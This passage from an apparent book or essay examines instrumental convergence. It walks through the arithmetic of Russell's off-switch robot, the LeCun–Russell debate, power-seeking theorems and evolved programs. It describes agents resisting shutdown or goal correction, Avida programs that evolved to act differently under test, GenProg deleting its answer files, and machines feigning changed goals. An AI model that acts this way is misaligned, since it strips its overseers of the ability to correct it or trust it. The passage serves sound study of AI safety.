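In 2019, Russell described his coffee robot as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent's actions affect which state comes next and some states bring a reward. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, although nothing in the model represents fear, hatred or a wish to live.

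The conclusion holds for any probability, however small, because pressing the button has no downside for the robot. In practice, resistance takes time and may fail. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, the expected value of doing nothing is 0.9. If making the switch-off impossible reduces the value by *k*, the expected value is 1 − *k*. Prevention is therefore worthwhile only if *k* is less than 0.1. If a second robot would finish the job 95 per cent of the time after the first was switched off, the risk of a switch-off lowers the expected value by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and almost any effort to prevent it is wasted.

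A robot with a continuing task has much more to lose. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. If no one will ever switch it off, the total value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If there is a 10 per cent chance after every step that someone switches it off for good, the expected value of each step is only 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 times that of the one before. The expected total is then 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2. The robot would therefore gain by giving up as much as 90.8 to remove the danger permanently.

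The difference between 0.1 and 90.8 comes from the length of time the robot's goal covers. In the table, the danger stays at 10 per cent per step and only the *discount factor*, which was 0.99 above, changes.

| Discount factor | Total without danger | Total with danger | Most it is worth paying for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 90.8 |
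| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 990.1 |

A robot that gives no weight to future rewards has no reason to protect itself, but one that weights them almost as heavily as present rewards has a strong reason even when the danger is slight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.1 per cent chance of being switched off at each step reduces the total discounted reward from 100 to about 91.

Designers can change the result by adding a penalty for interfering with the switch. A penalty of 0.2 is enough for the robot with a single errand, but the patient robot needs more than 90.8, and twice that if it expects to escape the penalty half the time. The penalty also has to cover more than breaking the switch, or the robot can still hide or talk its owner out of using it.

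Designers could instead reward the robot for being switched off. If the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 either way, it has no reason to resist, but if it gets more than 1 for being off, it has a reason to provoke its owner into using the switch.

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain whether their objectives are correct. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance that it would make its owner ill, worth −10. The owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off only if the coffee is harmful. The robot's expected value is 0.8 with a working switch and 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 without one, so it does better to leave the switch alone. This depends on the owner judging well and the robot remaining uncertain. A robot that is sure the coffee is harmless gains nothing from the switch and, as in Russell's original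 example, has a reason to disable it.

### The exchange between LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio

Researchers debated the argument publicly on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted the article he had written with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. LeCun raised five objections to the coffee robot example and later added an argument about orangutans.

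LeCun pointed out that the robot's self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived, and its owner can then turn it off. Russell did not answer this, and for a single errand LeCun is right, or nearly so. Bostrom notes that an agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, so it might go on checking forever if there were no penalty for doing so. But if the coffee robot is 99.9 per cent sure that it has delivered the coffee, staying on to check is worth at most 0.001 of the value of the delivery, and a tiny penalty for using electricity would outweigh that. LeCun's objection doesn't apply to what the robot does on the way to the coffee machine, or to jobs that never finish, such as running a power grid.

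LeCun also thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer maximised clicks. Russell replied that Facebook stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that it had still built that objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example shows that competent engineers can choose bad objectives, but also that they can correct them, as Facebook did.

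For mistakes that nobody foresees, LeCun wanted a way to add new terms to a machine's objective later, as education and laws do for people. He expected this to be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. Russell conceded that Facebook had done this, but he thought the platform was probably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a company that maximises profit and that nobody can switch off. Bostrom's argument also applies to changes of objective. If engineers are about to turn the coffee robot into a tea robot, the coffee is as unlikely to arrive as if they had switched the robot off, so the robot has the same reason to obstruct them. Any way of correcting a machine's objective therefore needs to be protected from interference by the machine.

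LeCun also argued that any machine is physically vulnerable. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one. Russell did not reply to this point. The objection concerns whether a robot would succeed in protecting itself. Vulnerability makes resistance more likely to fail and therefore less worthwhile, but it also means that the robot has more to protect itself from.

Zador objected that killing people would be a poor strategy for a robot, since other people would retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough not to fear retaliation could protect itself in gentler ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador gives a good reason to doubt that a robot would kill people, but in his force field example he concedes that it would protect itself.

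Finally, LeCun proposed a second machine designed only to neutralise a dangerous one. He argued that with similar computing power it would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Russell called a similar idea of Zador's terrifying and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that armed guardian machines could also have faulty objectives. LeCun instead compared the guardians to a police force with authority only over AI. His "every time" is too confident, because a specialised machine has the advantage in contests its designers prepared it for, and a machine trying to escape can look for one they did not prepare for.

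LeCun used orangutans to argue that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. If intelligent animals found dominance useful for everything else they wanted, he asked, why don't orangutans, which live mostly alone, try to dominate each other? Nobody in the thread responded to this argument. In Scientific American, he and Zador acknowledged that males occasionally fight over females, but found no such behaviour in females. The example is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to a desire for power. But an orangutan that feeds alone in a tree has little to gain from ruling others, so the instrumental argument doesn't predict that it will try. Orangutans also protect their lives, which is what Russell's example is about. And in people, at least, instrumental goals can be powerful, since many spend most of their waking hours earning money, though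 few value it for its own sake.

Bengio summed up the dispute as a question of whether people can solve *value alignment*, which means getting a machine's objectives to match what people want. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake. Bengio himself was unsure, and he also worried that someone would release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, a possibility that arguments about sensible designers cannot rule out.

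LeCun also remarked that essentially no AI system was then autonomous, and that systems learned to optimise an objective in advance and then carried out the task without regard to that objective. The first point is out of date, since coding agents now work through long tasks on their own. The second is related to Drexler's objection that the whole argument presupposes final goals, which a trained system may not have.

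### A theorem about shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace such examples with a proof. They asked what share of all possible reward functions would make avoiding shutdown the best choice for an agent.

A small example shows how the proof works. A robot can end up in the kitchen, in the garden, in the garage or switched off, and it can stay in any of these states forever. It maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18, or three quarters, the best plan avoids shutdown. If the robot could stay in 999 states besides being off, the share would be 99.9 per cent.

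The theorem generalises this. Suppose an agent can choose between two separate sets of long-run outcomes, and swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so it is usually the smaller set. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). For the small environment in the original paper, they raised the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters.

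Turner and colleagues also define power, roughly as the average reward an agent could get from a given state if it acted as well as possible under each of many reward functions. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. One that can choose the better of two states gets 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three gets 3/4. Extra options raise the average because any of them might turn out to have the highest reward.

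The proof covers agents that always act optimally in fully observable environments with a finite number of states. It counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward has no special reason to avoid being off, which agrees with the top row of the table above. The game Pac-Man meets the conditions. For most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, an optimal player avoids immediate death because many more outcomes are available to it alive.

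Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are rarely fully observable and trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to still apply. They also point out that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

### What philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Bostrom's thesis goes from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" in a single sentence. That inference is safe for Russell's robot, which cares only about coffee, but much less safe for a system with many goals.

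One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This matters for predictions of catastrophe, but not for the narrower question of whether machines would protect themselves.

In his next objection, he imagines that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the robot in the example above has 97 such states to choose from, along with the kitchen, garden and garage, then 97 per cent of the ways of ordering the rewards send it to Dreamland. Either engineers can solve the problem this way, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what the agent will do. This is a serious problem for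 the theorem as a forecast, because its result depends on how finely someone has divided up the world.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, and that it may not easily have had a rearranged version of them. His example is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make his preference a matter of luck. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others.

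How reliably training produces the right values is a separate question. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes are typical of simple systems. Russell had imagined a badly instructed AI that would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the request better than Russell's imaginary machine would, but weaker evidence of what a model would do during a task, which researchers have since tested directly.

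In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely random. Each way the world could turn out, including what Sia does, appeals to her to a random degree. If she has only two options, such as staying on and shutting down, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

With longer sequences of choices, some preferences do become more likely. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires, after which she will certainly take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times in three. She is also more likely to choose actions that give her more choices later, and somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Gallow warns that an action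 can be more likely in this sense and still be unlikely overall.

Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation. A preference for keeping later choices open can even work against it. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger, because the safe option leads to no further choices. This is consistent with the theorem of Turner and colleagues, in which agents avoid shutdown for the same reason.

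Gallow and Russell reach different conclusions because they assume different desires. Sia may like or dislike being off for its own sake, and if its desires are random, both are equally likely. Russell's robot doesn't care about being off for its own sake. It wants only to get coffee, which it can't do while off. Developers want systems that finish useful work, so a goal like the robot's seems more realistic than a random one. But developers can also train a system to accept being switched off, and neither assumption describes such a system.

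Christian Tarsney took a middle position in 2025. He accepted that power is useful for a wide range of final goals but doubted that this allows many predictions about an agent's behavior, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He thought predictions would be better for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

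In the same year, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raised a "timing problem" for the claim that rational agents preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it never has the goal while failing to take the necessary means. A person who loses interest in becoming a pianist and stops practising isn't irrational. A defender of Bostrom can reply that an agent may have to decide in advance. If the coffee robot learns on Monday that engineers will change its goal on Tuesday, it still wants coffee on Monday and can foresee that the change will mean less of it. This reply works for an agent that ranks all future outcomes by its present goal, but Southan, Ward and Semler's argument shows that this is an extra assumption, since an agent can take suitable means to its goals without ranking outcomes that way. The timing problem is also a weaker objection to the claim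 that rational agents preserve themselves, because a robot that lets someone switch it off may still have its goal when it does so.

### Cooperation that lasts while it pays

The same reasoning can make a machine behave sociably. An AI that trades with people will do better if they trust it, so it has a reason to keep its promises to them even if it doesn't care about them. In the earlier reciprocity example, where the helper loses 1 and the other side gains 3, an AI gains more by cooperating than by cheating if there is an 80 per cent chance of another round. An optimiser can work this out and cooperate without gratitude or guilt. If it then learns that the chance of another round has fallen to 20 per cent, it can expect only 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5 from continued cooperation, less than the 3 it would gain by cheating.

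A reputation extends this to people the machine may never meet again, since they can hear how it treated others. Suppose cheating would gain the machine 2 but, if anyone found out, lose it future business worth 40. Honesty is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. Below that, the machine has no reason to be honest. Bostrom ends his paper with a similar warning. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but it would change its behaviour at once if it predicted that destroying humanity would yield more.

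Dominance depends on circumstances in the same way. An optimiser has a reason to control others if they threaten it or hold something it needs. Bostrom notes that an agent among equally powerful competitors may lose more than it gains by trying to acquire more resources, which would give it a reason to leave them alone.

Evolved attachments are less sensitive to such calculations. The animal cares about a particular individual, and its care doesn't end as soon as the benefit does. A long-tailed tit that has mistaken unrelated chicks for kin keeps feeding them although its genes gain nothing. A mother doesn't exchange her sick child for a healthier one, and she grieves if it dies, though her care can no longer help it. The tits in poor condition that didn't help their relatives suggest that these attachments have limits too.

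An optimiser could have a reason to change its own final goals. Bostrom points out that it may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word when doing so no longer serves its goals. It might then adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. People sometimes change themselves in a similar way. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Frank's argument about guilt is similar, and both arguments depend on others being able to tell a real commitment from a pretended one. Thorstad notes that even current AI systems are hard to interpret. Until people can inspect a machine's goals, a machine that only claimed to have changed them could get the same deals and remain free to break its word.

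## Experiments with evolving programs and robots

The programs and robots in the following experiments came to protect themselves or help others only because some variants left more copies than others. Most consisted of a few dozen instructions or a few dozen numbers. None of them predicted how a shutdown would affect a goal, which a machine must do to protect itself as a means to that goal.

| Experiment | What offspring inherited | What decided how many there were | Length |
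|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A program's instructions | How fast the program copied itself and how long it escaped deletion | Up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, very roughly 9,000 generations |
| Avida | A program's instructions | How fast the program copied itself, which depended partly on solving logic problems | About 16,000 generations |
| Signalling robots | The settings of a neural network | Success at finding food | About 500 generations |
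| Food-sharing robots | 33 connection strengths in a neural network | Food kept and food received from others | 500 generations |
| Battery robots | Connection strengths in a neural network | Moving fast and away from walls | 200 generations |

### Parasites and resistance in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the biologist Thomas Ray (1991), describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The program finds its beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own share of processing time. The system occasionally flips a bit at random, which creates variation among the programs. When memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper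 starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but a program that makes errors moves up the queue.

A program in Tierra can't write over another program, but it can read its neighbour's instructions and run them. This made parasites possible. One flipped bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor turns the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying routine. If a complete program lies close enough, they find its copying routine and run it. Because they have only 45 instructions to copy, they need little processor time to reproduce.

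Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A full memory held about 375 programs, and each needed about 800 instructions to reproduce, so one generation took some 300,000 instructions and the parasites appeared after perhaps ten generations. Ray's laptop could run that many generations in less than an hour. When the parasites became too common, many found no host nearby. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered.

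Some hosts became resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two resistant 79-instruction programs, the parasite soon died out, although it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance, but 14 other parasites of the same length did not. Other programs exploited parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they loaded their own location and length into its processor, and from then on the parasite made copies of them.

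These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Among them, Ray found 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each passed control to the next. Then 27-instruction cheats evolved, which sat between two cooperators and captured control as it passed.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. This result goes further than the example of the program in the protected folder, because the threat in Tierra also evolved and nobody had planned a defence against it. But a resistant program has no more of a drive than the one in the folder. It carries out its instructions, and words such as "social" and "cheater"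 describe what those instructions do to neighbouring programs.

Selection did not always keep a population going, either. Two communities died out after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so a program of 80 instructions usually copied itself perfectly, while one of 1,400 averaged between 0.6 and 1.4 errors per copy. Ray suspected that such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. The larger programs had taken over because they did well at the time, and the later extinction could not affect that earlier selection.

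Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also thought real machine code might not evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it, and he noted that computer viruses copied themselves but did not evolve. In 1991, this brittleness was a good reason to doubt that software would evolve in the wild. It is a weaker reason now that language models can write the changes, though many such changes still fail, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's broken offspring showed.

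### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray wrote his first replicator by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that began with random programs that couldn't copy themselves, in several simple programming languages. In the basic procedure, two programs met at random, ran as one joined program that could overwrite any part of itself, and then separated. Although nobody scored the results, self-replicating programs tended to appear, even when the researchers added no random mutations, and the populations went on to develop more complex behaviour.

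This can happen without anyone rewarding copying. If a program by chance contains a few instructions that copy themselves into any program it interacts with, those instructions can multiply, as the program in the protected folder did, while programs that don't write to others don't increase.

The experiment removes one objection to the ecosystem scenario, that somebody must first build a replicator. The result is less surprising if replicators are common among random programs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search in another language, Lisp. *BFF* (2026), which builds on the work of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with raising the issue that self-replicators arise quickly by chance.

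If a language has 30 instructions, a particular copying routine of five instructions will turn up about once in 24 million random attempts, and one of 20 instructions about once in 3.5 × 10²⁹. Replicators can therefore arise by accident in languages where copying takes very little code. A large neural network is very unlikely to arise this way, so an AI system that copies itself is more likely to have learned to do so in training.

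### Complex abilities need useful steps

Darwin argued that complicated organs, whose parts may be useless on their own, evolve through simpler stages that are themselves useful. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this idea in Avida. Avida resembles Tierra, but programs that solve logic problems get extra processing time, which lets them copy themselves faster.

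Each population started as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not solve any problems. Programs ran faster if they solved any of nine problems. Solving the easiest doubled a program's speed, and solving the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. To solve EQU, a program had to compare two 32-digit strings of ones and zeros and mark every position where they matched. Each offspring replaced either its parent or one of the parent's neighbours, so the population stayed the same size.

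EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 that Lenski and colleagues rewarded only for EQU, even though these populations tried more variants on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). No single step was necessary, since EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler problems.

They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first program to solve EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the task, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed one of those simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by about half. Only two programs carried that harmful mutation without the next one. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, it could no longer solve EQU, so the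 new ability depended on an earlier mutation, as it did in the citrate-eating bacteria.

This makes it unlikely that an elaborate survival drive would evolve merely because the finished drive would be useful. Its parts would have to be useful before the drive was complete. For software, some of them plausibly are, such as restarting after a crash or saving a backup. Avida shows how selection can build on abilities that first spread for other reasons, but it does not show that abilities like restarting or saving a backup would combine into a drive.

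### Evolving around a test

Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop its programs from getting faster at copying themselves so that he could study something else. His system paused after each mutation and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

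The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. These programs appeared dead in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria then randomised the inputs. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from them in the main population. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the running population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

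The Avida case is relevant to Boudry and Friederich's reply about AI that behaves well only in order to be selected. The programs had no motives, yet they evolved to behave differently when tested, because the test removed variants that behaved the same whether or not they were being tested. This is good evidence for Müller and colleagues' warning that incomplete deletion favours whatever escapes it.

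However, these programs gained offspring from fast copying as soon as they left the test. A commercial language model that hides a trait from its developers gains no copies from that trait unless the trait also makes people use the model more or lets the model copy itself. Ofria eventually succeeded by watching how the programs actually reproduced. A company would find it harder to track how its model is copied once other people hold copies.

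Other programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection exploited the scores researchers used to breed them. GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty software, compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave it and all its rivals perfect marks. Another candidate, bred to sort lists of numbers, always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no numbers out of order. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk, but got tall, rigid ones that fell over instead.

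The program did not have to represent the test or its own fate to delete the answer files. It ran a harmful command and the scoring rule rewarded it, though the deletion might look like sabotage by an agent with something to hide.

Selection for a score can favour self-destruction. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the video game Q*bert. One player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which killed both. The player earned points for killing the enemy, and a bug kept the game from counting the player's death as a lost life. Copying depended on points, so the player that kept dying left more descendants.

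The clearest case of unrequested persistence in the collection is that programs bred by random mutation often fill up with idle instructions. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions, and each child gets one random change that breaks any working instruction it hits. Every child would be broken. If the program also had 180 idle instructions, 90 per cent of its children would work as well as it does. The idle instructions protect the program's offspring without improving its own score. They also make programs slow to run and hard to improve, which is the opposite of what the researchers want. For much the same reason, the mutation rate fell to zero in some experiments where it could evolve too.

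Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they chose their 32 cases from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that surprises happen but not how often. In the program repair cases, researchers eventually got the behaviour they wanted by correcting the scoring rule or banning certain actions.

Lehman and colleagues compare their examples with reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to get a high reward. The comparison is fair for GenProg and Sims's creatures, because gradient descent can also exploit a badly chosen score. It doesn't extend to the idle code, because gradient descent makes no offspring for that code to protect.

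### Hiding food and sharing it

Two Swiss laboratories, led by the engineer Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller, have used small wheeled robots to study how social behaviour evolves. A simple neural network controls each robot, and the robot's genome is a list of numbers that set the network's connection strengths. The researchers start with random genomes, measure how well the robots perform, and let the more successful ones contribute more to the next generation, with mutations and some mixing of genomes. Much of the evolution happens in simulation, because hundreds of generations with real robots would take too long.

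In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) let robots look for food in an arena. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. In early generations, the robots evolved to find the food but flashed their lights at random. As more of them gathered around the food, more blue light came from there, and other robots could benefit by following it to the food. According to National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, only eight robots fitted around the food, so latecomers had to push others aside.

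By the fiftieth generation, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than elsewhere. Discover's article of the same title reports that after about 500 generations, about 60 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, while about 10 per cent did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it. Some robots may have kept lighting up near the food because the benefit of hiding shrinks as fewer robots follow the light.

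Switching off a light near food requires no belief about what another robot knows, though headline writers called it deception. Lehman and colleagues describe related experiments in which some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competitors then evolved to show blue near poison. Other robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where rivals couldn't see them. The researchers had expected competing robots simply to keep their lights off.

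Such robots can also evolve social behaviours other than rivalry. In Waibel and colleagues' test of Hamilton's rule, each group of eight simulated robots pushed food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, *c*, or give it up so that the other seven shared a benefit, *b*. The researchers made some members of a group clones of each other to obtain five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1. They combined these levels with five ratios of *c* to *b* and ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for each of the 25 combinations.

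Since the first genomes were random, the robots began by sharing about half their items. Sharing became common wherever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and rare wherever it was smaller, as the rule predicts. Where relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, neither choice had an advantage, and the level of sharing drifted. On a standardised measure, it varied between populations more than ten times as much as it did when selection favoured one choice.

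The agreement is impressive because Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small, separate effects, whereas many mutations in the robots had large ones. When the researchers tested moderate mutations in two of the combinations, more than 40 per cent changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. We can learn less from this result about more complicated societies, because the researchers designed the experiment so that the value of sharing did not depend on how many others shared.

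Even when sharing gave the others 100 times what it took from the giver, unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing, while related robots shared almost everything. This supports Hendrycks's expectation that copies of one AI system could evolve to help each other without helping people. But the robots had no memory and could not recognise individuals, so they could not repay favours or build reputations, as people who deal with the same AI system for years can.

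Cooperation can evolve between unrelated robots when it benefits each of them. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that could earn fitness only by pushing tokens too heavy for one robot. Cooperation evolved in all 20 repetitions. When the researchers added small tokens that a robot could push alone for the same personal reward, unrelated robots switched to those. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, groups of relatives kept pushing the heavy tokens, which benefited everyone in the group.

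In another set of simulations, reported in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), 100 robots without memory evolved for 500 generations. Robots paired with their own clones came to help often in all ten runs. Those paired at random helped less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partner, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

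In all these experiments, people decided what counted as success and copied the winning genomes. A robot that kept food or information to itself could influence the copying only through its score. The experiments are therefore evidence about which social dispositions a given reward structure favours, and they would apply as much to AI agents bred by people as to agents evolving in the wild. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review from 2025, adds that inheritance need not pass from parent to child. In some swarms, robots pass on what they have learned and may reduce their own chances of survival to help robots that have the same information.

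### From a battery to an evolved preference

One robot experiment came especially close to hunger. Floreano and Keller describe robots that started in a dark arena with a full simulated battery, which ran down in 50 steps. Each trial lasted 150 steps, so a robot that never recharged would stand still for two thirds of it. A black patch in one corner, with a light tower behind it, recharged the battery instantly. The researchers gave fitness for turning the wheels fast and staying away from walls, but none for recharging.

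Researchers bred 100 robots for 200 generations on real hardware. The best ones explored widely, returned to a charging patch when about 10 per cent of their charge remained, and left at once. They had evolved internal signals that combined position with battery level, which let them head back in time. Staying on the patch would have kept their batteries full, but the patch was close to the walls, where robots scored little.

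This resembles an animal's homeostatic behaviour, and selection produced it without rewarding it directly. Because of how they were scored, the robots kept their batteries charged only as much as further driving required. The behaviour is a borderline case of a drive under the definition used here. An internal quantity guided it, but the researchers had supplied the battery sensor, and the robots used it in a single arena with one charging point.

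Selection can also act directly on avoiding capture. In another experiment, Floreano and Keller's prey robots were twice as fast as their predators but could sense them only from less than half a centimetre away. A prey robot's fitness was how long it stayed free. Over 100 generations in simulation, prey first drove fast, then waited and backed away from an approaching predator, and later spun on the spot so that their better sensors faced it sooner. Predators evolved counter-moves each time, and no strategy lasted. The prey evolved effective evasion, but only as a set of reactions suited to the current predator, whereas a frightened animal can also learn which places to avoid.

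None of these robots could learn during its life. Animals can, and their drives guide which results they try to repeat. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) investigated whether natural selection could supply that guidance. Each agent in their simulation inherited two parts. One rated the agent's situation as better or worse and stayed fixed for life. No programmer specified which situations it should rate as good. The other part chose actions and changed with experience, so that actions followed by better ratings became more likely.

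Suppose two agents learn equally well, but one inherits a high rating for being near food and the other for being near predators. The first learns to approach food and may live to reproduce, while the second learns to approach predators and soon dies. Selection therefore acts on what the agents treat as good, and learning turns those ratings into behaviour. The inherited ratings work much like the cues, such as sweetness, that Tooby and Cosmides describe.

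Populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with either alone. An idea that the psychologist James Mark Baldwin published in 1896 suggests one reason for this. An individual born with imperfect instincts can make up for them by learning and live long enough to reproduce, which gives selection more time to improve what its descendants inherit. Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to see how stable it was.

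This is the closest early test of whether a machine can evolve something like a drive, because selection shaped lasting preferences as well as particular movements. The organisms lived in a small artificial world, and the researchers had designed them with separate parts for evaluating and acting. The ability to have preferences was therefore built in, and selection determined only what those preferences were.

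Developers supply the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, so the model does not inherit its evaluation function. To evolve preferences in AI systems as Ackley and Littman did in their agents, someone would have to give many systems different inherited evaluation functions, let each system learn from its own, and copy the functions of the systems that lasted.

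## Machine counterparts of emotion

An engineer can try to give a machine something like hunger or fear without evolving it over many generations, by designing a reward that works like hunger or by training a model on the writings of people who have emotions. Either method might produce an emotion in the functional sense, but neither would settle whether the machine feels anything.

### Why a busy agent needs interruptions

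In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, answered him in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). Simon was explaining human behaviour, but his reasoning applies to any agent that has many needs, can do only a few things at once, and lives in an unpredictable world.

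Such an agent can queue its goals and deal with them one by one. This works if the goals together take up a small part of its time and if each one enters the queue early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to begin while the animal still has the energy to search for food. But some events need an immediate response. Simon therefore added a process that keeps checking for urgent events in the background and can interrupt the current task. He identified emotion with this interruption.

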